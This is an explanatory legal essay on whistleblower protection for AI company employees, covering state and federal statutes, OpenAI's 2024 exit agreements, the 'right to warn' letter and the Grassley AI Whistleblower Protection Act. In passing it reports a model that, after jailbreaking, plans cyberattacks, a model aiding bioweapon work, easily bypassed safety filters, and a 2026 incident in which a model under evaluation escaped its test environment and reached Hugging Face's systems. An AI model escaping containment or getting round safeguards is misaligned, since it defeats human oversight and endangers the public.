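# Whistleblower protection and the legal recognition of catastrophic AI risk

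## What whistleblower laws protect, and why AI warnings fell outside them

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblower protection is also one of the first areas where US lawmakers have written catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence into statute. The issue drew wide attention in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology they were building. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which had not become law by August 2026. California enacted SB 53, a statute on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It protects certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk".

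All of this builds on much older laws, which exist because employees often see wrongdoing long before any regulator does, and many will keep quiet if they could be fired for speaking up. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, treats whistleblower statutes as essentially a way for government to gather information. The state interferes a little with an employer's freedom of contract and in return learns things it would otherwise miss. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers' tips account for around 70 percent of the money the federal government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion.

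### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to specify whom it covers, what they may report, how sure they must be, and who may receive the report. A report that meets all these conditions is a *protected disclosure*. The law must also set out what a worker can obtain from an employer who retaliates. A report that fails even one condition is unprotected, so a worker with an accurate and important warning may have no case because she was a contractor or because she told a journalist.

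Contractors are often unprotected because some statutes cover only "employees" and define the word to exclude them. This is a serious omission in AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do).

A whistleblower law's *reporting channels* are the people and bodies who may receive a protected report. These usually include supervisors and government agencies but not newspapers. One exception is a 1980 federal statute, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026), that protects school employees who tell the public about asbestos in their buildings. The main reason for restricting channels is to protect trade secrets. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure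 about a new AI model, a company could acquire a rival's methods by hiring away one engineer, and a public account of a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it.

Remedies usually aim to restore the worker's job and lost wages, and sometimes include damages. Retaliation is hard to prove because employers seldom admit why they fired someone. Some federal statutes lighten the worker's burden of proof. Under the economic stimulus act of 2009, a worker had to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the reprisal, and the timing alone could be enough to show this. The employer then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Deadlines can be short. The Congressional Research Service compilation lists 90 days for a complaint under one asbestos statute and 180 days under the antitrust statute.

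Most of the statutes discussed here protect a *reasonable belief*, even if it turns out to be false. Suppose a technician at a waterworks sees a gauge showing a poisonous level of chlorine and calls the health department, but inspectors find that the gauge is faulty and the water is clean. Her employer may not fire her for the call, because anyone in her place could have believed the gauge. If she had known it was broken, she would not be protected. The worker must actually hold the belief (the subjective test), and a reasonable person must be able to hold it (the objective test), as the National Law Review notes of federal securities law. In *James W. Deaton v. Department of Agriculture* (1992), the Federal Circuit held that courts must measure reasonableness at the time of the disclosure.

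New York used to require more than reasonable belief. In *Quirk v Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the state's Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a worker's suit and restated that section 740 of the Labor Law "requires proof of an actual violation". Under that rule, the waterworks technician would have lost. The current text, which requires only reasonable belief, took effect on January 26, 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

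### Illegality and danger

AI warnings fell outside whistleblower laws because of limits on which reports those laws protect. *Illegality-based protection* covers only reports of a suspected breach of law. *Danger-based protection* covers reports of a danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters more than any other state's because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. It is illegality-based, meaning that a report must concern a violation of law. Within that limit it is strong. The text reproduced by FindLaw covers violations of any state or federal statute and of any local, state or federal rule, and it also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. California also allows employees to report some dangers to themselves. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*,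 a notice for university staff, includes "unsafe working conditions or work practices" among the things they may report. A laboratory worker can therefore report fumes that threaten her colleagues, but this category does not extend to a product that threatens people outside the workplace.

New York's section 740, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, now takes the wider approach. The old version required a violation of law that also endangered the public. Since 2022, an employee may report anything she reasonably believes either is unlawful or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

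The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 uses nearly the same phrase, in a provision the Department of Justice quotes in its *White v. Lachance* brief, and courts have had decades to interpret it. But the Act covers only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a safety researcher at OpenAI cannot invoke it.

The table compares the three laws, with California's remedies partly from a notice by the California Department of Industrial Relations.

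| | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | Federal Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Federal employees and applicants |
| What they may report | Violations of law | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Violations of law; gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
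| Required belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Who may receive the report | Government agencies; a superior; a colleague with power to investigate or correct | A supervisor; a public body, usually after notice to the employer | No fixed list, but no other law may specifically prohibit the disclosure |
| Remedy | Job and lost wages; penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the employee | Job or front pay; lost wages; penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages for willful violations | Complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, then appeal |

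New York's notice requirement affects anyone who would warn about a model before its release. The employee must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She may skip this step if the danger is "imminent and serious", which could be hard to argue about a system still in testing. She may also skip it if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. This second exception looks more useful for an engineer whose managers have read the test results and decided to release the model anyway.

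*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes state law as patchy, with states other than New York generally protecting only reports of legal violations. Illinois is now another exception, because its General Assembly extended the state's statute to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers from January 1, 2025. The statute requires only a "good faith belief", which may prove easier to satisfy than a reasonable belief. In June 2024, however, Illinois law still covered only reports of violations.

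The narrower approach has some merit because a law that protects workers who report crimes can rely on what legislators and regulators have already prohibited companies from doing. If the law instead protects warnings about danger, a worker has to judge how serious the risk is, perhaps with partial information, and a court later has to decide whether her judgment was reasonable. This is tolerable for a danger like a cracked pipe, but harder when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

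### The federal patchwork

No general federal whistleblower law covers private-sector employees. Congress has instead passed laws that protect workers in particular industries or those who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces more than twenty of these laws, covering areas such as airlines, nuclear plants, pipelines, food, consumer products, securities, tax and money laundering.

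US whistleblower law grew piecemeal, often after something had gone wrong. Luskin traces protections for nuclear workers to 1978, for airline workers to 2000 and for Wall Street to 2010. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the two best-known financial statutes followed disasters, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Industries that have not yet had a disaster are unlikely to have a whistleblower law of their own.

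Several of these provisions protect reports of danger. Railroad workers may report "hazardous safety or security conditions", and the 2009 stimulus act protected reports of substantial and specific danger connected with its funds. The Department of Energy extends similar protection to its contractors' employees, under rules it sets out in *Dr. Shou Yuan Zhang*, a decision on one such employee's complaint. An engineer who works for a contractor at a federal nuclear laboratory can therefore report a danger to the public without naming a broken law, but loses that right on moving to an AI company. Congress had no AI industry in view when it wrote these laws, so the gap does not reflect a considered decision to give AI engineers less protection. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a commentary by two nonprofits on the Grassley bill, likewise criticizes the existing laws as a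 patchwork designed for other industries.

Judges have filled some of the gaps in these statutes. In many states, an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established "public policy", and this rule often covers reports that protect the public. But protection depends so much on the court that even a lawyer may be unable to tell an employee, before she risks her career, whether she will have a case.

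### An engineer's position in 2024

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine safety evaluation then finds that, with some jailbreaking (prompting that defeats the model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to evade, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to an appropriate government agency.

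Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. Some American criminal statutes are very broad, so a creative prosecutor might find a crime in the company's conduct after a disaster, but before one the illegality is uncertain at best. In a second example, from LawAI, the company does not even make false statements. It deploys its model even though the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Unless some law or regulation forbade the deployment, section 1102.5 would not protect the tester who told the government.

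The reasonable-belief test protects a worker who is wrong about the facts, and probably one who makes a sensible mistake about whether a statute applies, but her belief must still concern an existing law. The worker in the first example might meet this requirement, because false public statements can amount to fraud on investors or customers. An engineer whose employer had been reckless but candid would have much more trouble. The signatories complained of this gap in 2024, saying that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

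Trade secret law has the same condition. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". Evaluation results for an unreleased model may well be trade secrets, so an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law could be sued as well as fired. Section 1102.5 itself leaves employers free to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

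Lawmakers who drop illegality as the test for protection need another test. One option is whether the conduct violated the company's own policies. An expert group that California's governor convened on frontier AI accepted that workers should be able to report lawful dangers, but its draft seemed to limit protection to reports of policy violations. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI called this limitation highly unusual and advised against it. The objection is a good one, since staff at a company with no policy on biological weapons would have no violation to report. Luskin also wants to protect employees who report broken safety protocols, but avoids this problem by adding that protection to other grounds. The other option is to use danger itself as the test, which requires someone to define which dangers count.

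A legislature that protects warnings about a danger must define which warnings count, and in doing so it partly recognizes the danger. Once the definition is in force, a court may have to decide whether an engineer had good reason to fear a catastrophe from a piece of software, which no court would otherwise have had reason to consider. But this recognition is limited. Bullock and Arnold count it in favor of the federal bill that it "imposes no affirmative obligations on affected companies". Under such a law, a company could listen to its engineer's warning, release the model unchanged and still comply fully, as long as it did not punish her for speaking.

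## The 2024 "right to warn" letter

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's exit papers forbade people leaving the company to criticize it. This was a more immediate obstacle for them than the gaps in whistleblower law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The news site Vox revealed the terms on May 17, 2024, in a story that Willison (2024) quotes. Departing employees who signed promised not to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admit that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, they could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had received as part of their pay and had worked there long enough to own. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

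The papers combined two restrictions. A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal inside information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about the agreements, argues that signing also exposed people to unlimited liability, so one critical blog post could in principle have ruined its author. That may overstate the danger, since Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI testing organization METR, signed the agreement and later learned from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable, according to a comment collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Even with that advice, few people would risk most of their savings by criticizing the company.

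Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He later said that the paperwork and the company's messages had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity's value at nearly $2 million. In an online discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 percent of everything his family owned. Refusing left him free to call OpenAI reckless, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing the internal facts that had led him to think so.

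OpenAI retreated within a week of the Vox story. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, although Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing it. On May 23 the company told former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that most former employees would be released from their existing clauses, except where the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

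Some people received only a notice that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the non-disparagement agreement, which thezvi objects is much weaker than revoking it. OpenAI did release Jeremy Schlatter from his non-disparagement clause, but he realized that he still couldn't mention that the clause had existed, and had to write to the company for permission. Kokotajlo got his equity back because of press coverage, since whistleblower law had offered him very little. The ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in force.

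### What the signatories asked for

Less than two weeks later, on June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Time reported that eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said these current employees feared retaliation, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and particularly wanted to show that the demands were not only about OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

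The signatories list risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could cause human extinction. In their references, they quote the US government on fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, Google DeepMind on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a statement about extinction signed by more than 1,000 people.

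They addressed their demands to companies rather than to Congress, and asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
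3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may also raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the promise about confidential information, once an adequate anonymous process exists for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, employees should use it first. Until then, they keep their freedom to go to the public. In either case, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

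The signatories do not say who decides whether a process was adequate or whether it has failed. Suppose an engineer uses such a process to report that her company rushed a safety test, and the board investigates, declares itself satisfied and releases the model. The process may have failed, or it may have worked and produced an answer she dislikes. The promise is worth very little if the company decides, but if the employee decides, the company has promised to tolerate nearly any leak by someone who has tried the official route and lost.

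### "Risk-related concerns"

All four principles depend on the phrase "risk-related concerns" or a close variant, which the signatories never define. They set no minimum severity or likelihood for a risk, and do not require reasonable grounds for believing in it. Both an engineer who thinks a chatbot gives biased career advice and one who has seen a model help design a pathogen would qualify. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the policy "arbitrarily broad and underdefined".

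The breadth was at least partly deliberate. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, wrote that he did not think these issues were specific to any one kind of harm, and he hoped for support from people who work on fairness and on open-source software as well as from those who worry about catastrophe. One of his examples also suggests a problem with a definition based on outcomes. Hilton imagined that the team responsible for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of published commitments on how the company will test for severe risks, might get too little time to do the work properly. Its members would know that the company was breaking a commitment, but with the tests unfinished they could not say whether the model was dangerous. A rule that protected only warnings of catastrophe might exclude them.

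The signatories could have borrowed OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risks, which Grassley (2024) later quoted in a letter to the company. It covered risks that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. Using this definition would have excluded most of the harms on the signatories' list. It would also have let a company define what its staff could complain about.

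Leaving the phrase open was therefore sensible for public criticism that reveals no secrets, and for reports to a board or a regulator, where a trivial complaint does little damage. But it weakened the promise about confidential information, because nobody can undo a publication and a company can hardly agree in advance to every leak that an employee considers risk-related.

### The argument and the replies to it

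The signatories start from the fact that AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders cannot find out, such as what the systems can do and how well the safeguards work. This is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that insiders are also better judges of danger. An engineer may know exactly how a model scored on a test but have no special insight into whether the score points to a disaster, and colleagues with the same data may disagree with her. The signatories also gave outsiders little to check, because the letter describes no particular incident. Platformer asked about this omission in an article titled *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Confidentiality agreements may well explain the lack of detail, but readers still had to trust that employees knew something worth hearing.

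According to the signatories, companies in June 2024 had "only weak obligations" to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories said these companies had strong financial reasons to avoid scrutiny, and did not believe that special forms of corporate governance could change this. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and would keep engaging with governments and others, while Google declined to comment. OpenAI had also just formed a Safety and Security Committee, but VentureBeat noted that it included many of the company's board members, which makes it an example of the internal governance that the signatories distrusted.

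Two former OpenAI researchers said that they had raised concerns internally, one with little effect and the other at the expense of his job. Kokotajlo said that he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was that he had leaked information. Both men were in dispute with OpenAI, and thezvi, who finds Aschenbrenner's account persuasive, stresses that it is only one side of the story.

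A better objection to this part of the argument is that weak oversight calls for regulation, and that employees are poor substitutes for regulators. The signatories largely accept this, since they claim a special role for employees only "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Their case weakens as oversight improves, but it would not disappear. Luskin points out that even established agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) depend heavily on whistleblowers.

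Critics mostly attacked the claim that confidentiality agreements silence employees. Achiam answered that staff had always been free to discuss the risk of catastrophe in public, and that they did so constantly with the support of their companies' leaders. He said the only restriction was on disclosing confidential information, which he thought could be "outright dangerous" even when well intentioned. In his view, the signatories were in effect asking for safety staff to be allowed to disclose whatever they saw fit. He also predicted that product teams would respond by no longer inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. If that happened, safety staff would learn less about the risks they might need to warn about.

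Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted this prediction. She wrote that colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience only partly answers Achiam, since an employee who objects in an internal meeting reveals nothing to outsiders.

The signatories' more direct reply, according to thezvi's summary of explanations by William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, was that they wanted to make companies create a reporting process that people would really use. A company has little reason to create one if it faces no consequences for failing to do so. The risk of public disclosure gives it a reason, because a good process would remove most of that risk. This makes sense as an incentive, but the harm from a leak does not depend on how the company has behaved. Detailed results showing how a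 model helped make a weapon would be just as useful to a terrorist if the company had no reporting process.

Thezvi makes a similar objection. He supports the other demands but thinks the promise about confidential information goes too far. He argues that in a true emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, although he thinks she shouldn't be sued. But this relies on people sacrificing their careers, which few are willing to do.

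Barnes did not remember the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, the biggest obstacles to criticism were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to seem neutral. By informal power she meant, for example, that a company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for her friends on its staff. Her account supports the signatories on confidentiality. It also suggests that even a perfect ban on retaliation would leave many people reluctant to speak, because courts are unlikely to order a company to be keen to work with a critic.

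The letter's last premise is that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". This was right about California but too broad for the whole country, because New York's law covers more. Lawrence Lessig, who represented Kokotajlo for free, made the same complaint about the law as the letter. Thezvi concludes from this that safety regulation helps whistleblowers even if it is hard to enforce, because employees can report violations of each new rule.

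Even if all of these premises are true, the remedy is odd. The signatories say that nobody can rely on companies to share information voluntarily, and then ask the companies for voluntary commitments. A public pledge would have had some value, because breaking it would be embarrassing, and embarrassment had worked on OpenAI in May. But an employee deciding whether to risk her job would want a promise she could enforce.

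### The complaint to the SEC and Grassley's letter

One or more anonymous whistleblowers instead argued that OpenAI's agreements were themselves illegal. They filed a complaint with the SEC, which regulates the securities markets and has rules against non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. Their lawyers then sent a letter to the SEC's chair, dated July 1, 2024, and the Washington Post reported the complaint and the letter on July 13.

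KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Employees also needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law, and had to give up the payments Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell all current and former employees that they had a right to report violations.

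These allegations come from one side's lawyers. Luskin, who was the firm's press contact at the time, later wrote that OpenAI claims to have corrected the agreements.

The complaint had a clear legal advantage over the open letter, because the whistleblowers only had to show that the contracts obstructed reports to the government, not that AI was dangerous. This also limited what they could win. If the SEC had granted every request, OpenAI engineers could have reported securities violations without fear of breaching their contracts, but an engineer who found that a model could help build a weapon would still have needed a violation of law to report. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' attorney, wrote to the SEC about "the risks associated with the advancement of AI", but the legal claim was about the contracts.

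Senator Grassley's office obtained a copy of the lawyers' letter. He said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On August 1 he wrote to Altman, citing the complaint, the "right to warn" letter, and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had hurried safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date.

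Grassley asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether the company had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He set a deadline of August 15. The question about permission addressed the central complaint, since an employee who needs her employer's permission to report the company will probably not report it.

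Grassley accurately described the open letter as a demand for freedom to warn regulators and the public. His own stated concern was only that employees be able to make "protected disclosures to government regulators". He did not ask whether they could speak to anyone else.

### Three meanings of "right"

The open letter's title conflates three possible meanings of a "right to warn". The first is an employment right that forbids an employer to punish an employee for giving a warning. The second is a freedom to speak publicly, including to journalists. The third is the public's claim to be told about dangers it may suffer.

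These can exist separately. An employee who may safely write to a government agency has an employment right, but she is not free to speak publicly if she would lose her job for sending the same message to a newspaper. She could have both the right and the freedom while the public had no claim to be told, because that claim would require somebody to have a duty to speak, and she would be free to say nothing.

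The signatories ask for the employment right and for the freedom to speak publicly, with limits on confidential material. They rely on the public's claim only in their reasoning, when they describe employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Kokotajlo went further in his own statement, writing that "we owe it to the public" to do better. Yet under the four principles, a company could publish nothing itself as long as it allowed its employees to speak, and an employee who knew of a grave danger could stay silent. If the public has a claim to be told, it seems fairer to hold the company to it than an individual engineer, since the company has the test results and decides whether to release the model.

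Later lawmakers mainly took up the employment right. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but would not extend the same protection to employees who warn the press. Luskin notes that it would also prevent employees from signing these protections away in a contract, which directly addresses the problem of the exit agreements. California's SB 53 also takes up the employment right, and it does a little to meet the public's claim by requiring developers to report certain serious incidents, though to the state rather than the public.

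## "Substantial and specific danger": the standard in the federal AI bills

Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, nine months after his letter to Altman. Two Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored it. The bill, S. 1792, would bar employers from punishing current and former employees or contractors who report certain matters to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. Senator Chris Coons, one of the Democrats, shared the worry that the signatories of the 2024 letter had started from. According to his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), he said he had long been concerned that tech companies knew much more about the harms of their products than regulators, researchers or the public did.

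The bill's sponsors took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees and placed it inside a longer definition. The bill does not use the word "catastrophic" or set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Whether an AI engineer could safely report a possible catastrophe would depend on how courts read the phrase and the words around it.

### Stolen models and broken laws

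The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let a person, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology". For example, an engineer might find that her company keeps the weights of its newest model (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model) on a poorly protected server. She could report this even if nobody had tried to steal the weights, and she would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that the poor security broke any law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about weak security of this kind.

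This is the most generous part of the bill, but it has two limits. One is the word "emerging", which restricts the provision to systems at least comparable to what people generally consider state-of-the-art at the time of the lapse. This excludes trivial software, but it also means that a model is no longer covered once it falls too far behind its competitors. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out, but an engineer worried about the theft of a two-year-old system might have to rely on another part of the bill.

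The other limit is that a person must be able to acquire the technology. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues use this incident to argue for the bill, imagining an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand and told the government. The weakness she spotted probably would not meet the bill's definition of a security vulnerability, though most people would call it one, because the danger was that the model would get out and attack someone, not that someone would acquire it. She would have to report it as an AI violation instead.

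The first of two kinds of AI violation is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use of artificial intelligence". Read literally, this is broad enough to include an AI startup's failure to pay its programmers the overtime they are owed under federal law. It also covers fraud by companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives this example, known as "AI washing", and notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for it.

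However, only violations of federal law count, and Congress has passed little that restricts what frontier developers may build or release. An employee who reported that her company had broken California's SB 53 would not be reporting a federal violation. She could use California's general whistleblower statute, but an employee in a state with weaker law might have no protection. This half of the definition covers only reports of illegal conduct, so it has the same weakness for AI safety as earlier laws.

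The bill's definition of an "artificial system" could also cause trouble, because it excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded, such as a word processor". The sponsors presumably wanted to exclude complaints about minor features such as autocorrect. But companies now build their most capable models into word processors, and an employer's lawyer could argue that the law does not cover a danger arising from such a product. The argument is fairly weak, because the bill defines artificial intelligence in five alternative ways, and one of them ("a set of techniques, including machine learning") does not depend on the term "artificial system".

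### Reporting a failure to respond

The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This danger-based provision is the main reason supporters prefer the bill to state law. "Violation" is a strange label for such a failure, since no statute forbids it and it would bring no penalty.

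The provision goes further than the federal Whistleblower Protection Act by adding national security to public health and safety. This matters for AI because an employee might learn that a model could help a hostile government break into military networks, but be unable to say that any particular member of the public was in danger.

In another respect, the bill's standard is narrower than the one for federal employees. An employee covered by the bill must report that someone responded to a substantial and specific danger badly or not at all, whereas a federal employee only has to report the danger. Summaries of the bill tend to miss this. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill's defining feature as protection for employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. The Office of Senator Chris Coons comes closer, with "failures to respond to substantial dangers", but omits the word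 "specific".

The difference is clearest when someone reports a danger as soon as she discovers it. Suppose a biologist who tests models finds on Monday morning that a new one gives working instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, and she tells her manager at once. The company has not yet had time to respond, so her report describes a danger but no failure to respond to it. If the manager fires her that afternoon, the firing is a poor response to the danger, but it came after her report and so cannot be what she was reporting. Read strictly, the bill would protect her only if the company had ignored her first report and she had complained again before being fired.

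The bill's sponsors almost certainly did not intend to leave the biologist out, and a court could avoid this result. The bill protects information "regarding" an AI violation, a loose word, and a judge might accept that training such a model without safeguards was already a failure. Judges also often read employment protections generously, because a narrow reading would defeat their purpose. But the biologist cannot know in advance what a judge will decide years later.

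There is a case for requiring a failure, because frontier AI companies deliberately search for dangerous capabilities, and finding one may only show that their testing works. If the company in the example had locked the model down on Monday afternoon, an employee who wrote to a senator about it on Tuesday would have no misconduct to report. Requiring a failure keeps the law focused on what companies do about danger, which they can control, rather than on what their models can do.

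This argument would be stronger if the bill protected disclosures to the press, but the Grassley bill protects an employee only when she reports to her superiors or the government. The government might well want to know that a model can help make a pathogen even if the company has behaved perfectly. If whistleblower laws are mainly a way for the government to gather information, as LawAI argues, then an unnecessary report does little harm, while the lack of a necessary one could do a great deal. Congress could keep the sponsors' wording and add a few words to protect reports of the danger itself.

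The sponsors did not define "appropriately", which creates a further difficulty. Suppose the company adds a filter that stops most requests for dangerous instructions, and the biologist shows that a determined user can get around it in an afternoon. Her managers think the filter is adequate, but she disagrees. To have a case, she would need to reasonably believe both that the danger was substantial and specific and that the filter was not an appropriate response to it. Good faith alone would not be enough, although Luskin describes the bill as requiring no more than that. A court would probably look at what other companies do, any government guidance, and the company's own promises. A published company policy against releasing any model with this ability would be strong evidence for her. She could still win without such a policy, but she would have much less evidence.

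The bill's definition refers to "any failure" without specifying whose. Legal 500 reads the provision as covering an AI company's failure, which is the natural case, but the wording could also help an evaluator at an outside testing firm who wants to report that a client has ignored her results. Her own employer has done nothing wrong, but it might fire her to keep the client.

### How the standard works for federal employees

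The phrase "substantial and specific danger" entered federal law with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, whose whistleblower provisions Congress strengthened in 1989. The Senate committee that reported the 1978 legislation explained the phrase with two examples. The law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was failing to protect the environment.

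The EPA employee may well be describing the larger harm, since pollution kills many people and reactors rarely fail. The engineer gets protection because he has named something that could go wrong and that someone else can inspect. The committee did not require him to wait for an accident, or to show that one was likely that year or that anyone had mishandled the problem. He is the standard's original example, but if he worked at an AI company and reported an equivalent fault on the day he found it, the Grassley bill's requirement of a failure to respond could leave him unprotected.

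Courts have since decided less obvious cases. In 2003, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers. She said, among other things, that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her, and her case reached the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit twice.

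The first decision in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, in 2008, helps people who want to report a disputed danger. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had asked whether reasonable people could disagree about the policy Chambers criticized. The Federal Circuit held that this test applies to claims of gross mismanagement, not to claims of public danger. An employer therefore cannot defeat a warning of danger merely by showing that the underlying policy is debatable. Respected AI researchers disagree about nearly every severe risk, so the rejected test would have excluded most of the important warnings about AI.

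In its second decision, in 2010, the court set out three factors for judging a danger:

- how likely the harm is, with no protection for harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions;
- when the harm may occur, with more weight for harm in the near future than in the distant future;
- what kind of harm it is, meaning how bad the consequences could be.

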